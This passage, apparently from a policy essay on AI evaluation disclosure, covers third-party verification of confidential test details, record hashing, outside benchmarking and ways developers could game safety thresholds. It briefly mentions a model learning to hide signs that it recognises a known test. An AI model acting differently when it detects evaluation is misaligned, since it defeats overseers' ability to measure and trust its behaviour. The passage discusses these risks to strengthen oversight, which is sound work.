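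Alder 2's developer could use the method to make its last item more specific. It might forecast 12 unsafe answers per 100,000 messages and state that the claim would no longer hold if the observed rate exceeded 36. Given the errors OpenAI found, a much lower limit would often produce false alarms.

### Who can check confidential details

A developer can publish nearly everything in Alder 2's disclosure. It may have good reason to withhold the wording of its hidden instructions, the details of a classifier or the questions in a weapons test. Under STREAM, it can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party confirms them in the published report.

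The value of that confirmation depends on what the outside evaluator checked. METR said it took OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on trust. The confirmation would be stronger if the evaluator stated that it had compared content hashes of the tested and served files, read the test logs and rerun a sample of prompts on both versions. The evaluator should also state whether the developer could have blocked publication, as OpenAI could with parts of METR's reports.

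A regulator with legal powers, such as the EU's AI Office, is in the best position to demand the records, if it has enough technical staff to read them. A private evaluator may have the skills but depends on the developer for access. One sensible arrangement would be for the regulator to choose the evaluator and pay it with money from the developer, so that the evaluator doesn't lose its next contract for reporting an unwelcome finding.

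On release day, the developer could also publish a hash of its full confidential record. Nobody could read the record from the hash, but after an incident, an investigator could use the hash to check that the developer had not rewritten the record.

Outsiders can do some checks without confidential access. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation correctly identified the better-behaved of two models about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough to spot a large discrepancy but not to settle a dispute over a point or two.

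Such checks are rare. According to *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party. When several organizations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for outsiders who benchmark models in good faith, because many companies' terms discourage such testing. To qualify, researchers would have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider.

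### How companies could game the thresholds

A company could get around any fixed threshold by training its model on the test questions, so that the score stays inside the margin while behaviour gets worse elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly and letting qualified outsiders use questions the developer has never seen, though they expect this only to reduce the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues also recommend keeping some tests secret, because a model could learn to hide the signs that it has recognized a known test.

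When the test questions change, this year's scores can't be compared with last year's. To compare the two versions, the developer has to run the new questions on the old version too, which it can do only if it has kept a working copy. A disclosure rule should therefore require developers to preserve each fully evaluated version for as long as they rely on its results.

A company could also repeat a comparison until it passes. If the deployed version is worse by exactly the margin, a single run passes by chance about 2.5% of the time, but at least one of five independent runs passes about 12% of the time. Registering the test in advance and publishing every run would prevent this. Comparing each update with the last fully evaluated version would stop a company from splitting a large change into several small ones.

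A developer could most easily game the comparison by choosing a generous margin at the start. With a margin of 3 points, Alder 2 would have passed its harmful-request comparison, even though the result shows it probably got worse. A regulator could set a maximum margin for tests of the most serious dangers. For other tests, the developer should have to publish the margin before the run and explain why it considers an increase of that size acceptable, in terms of consequences such as the expected number of extra unsafe answers a month.
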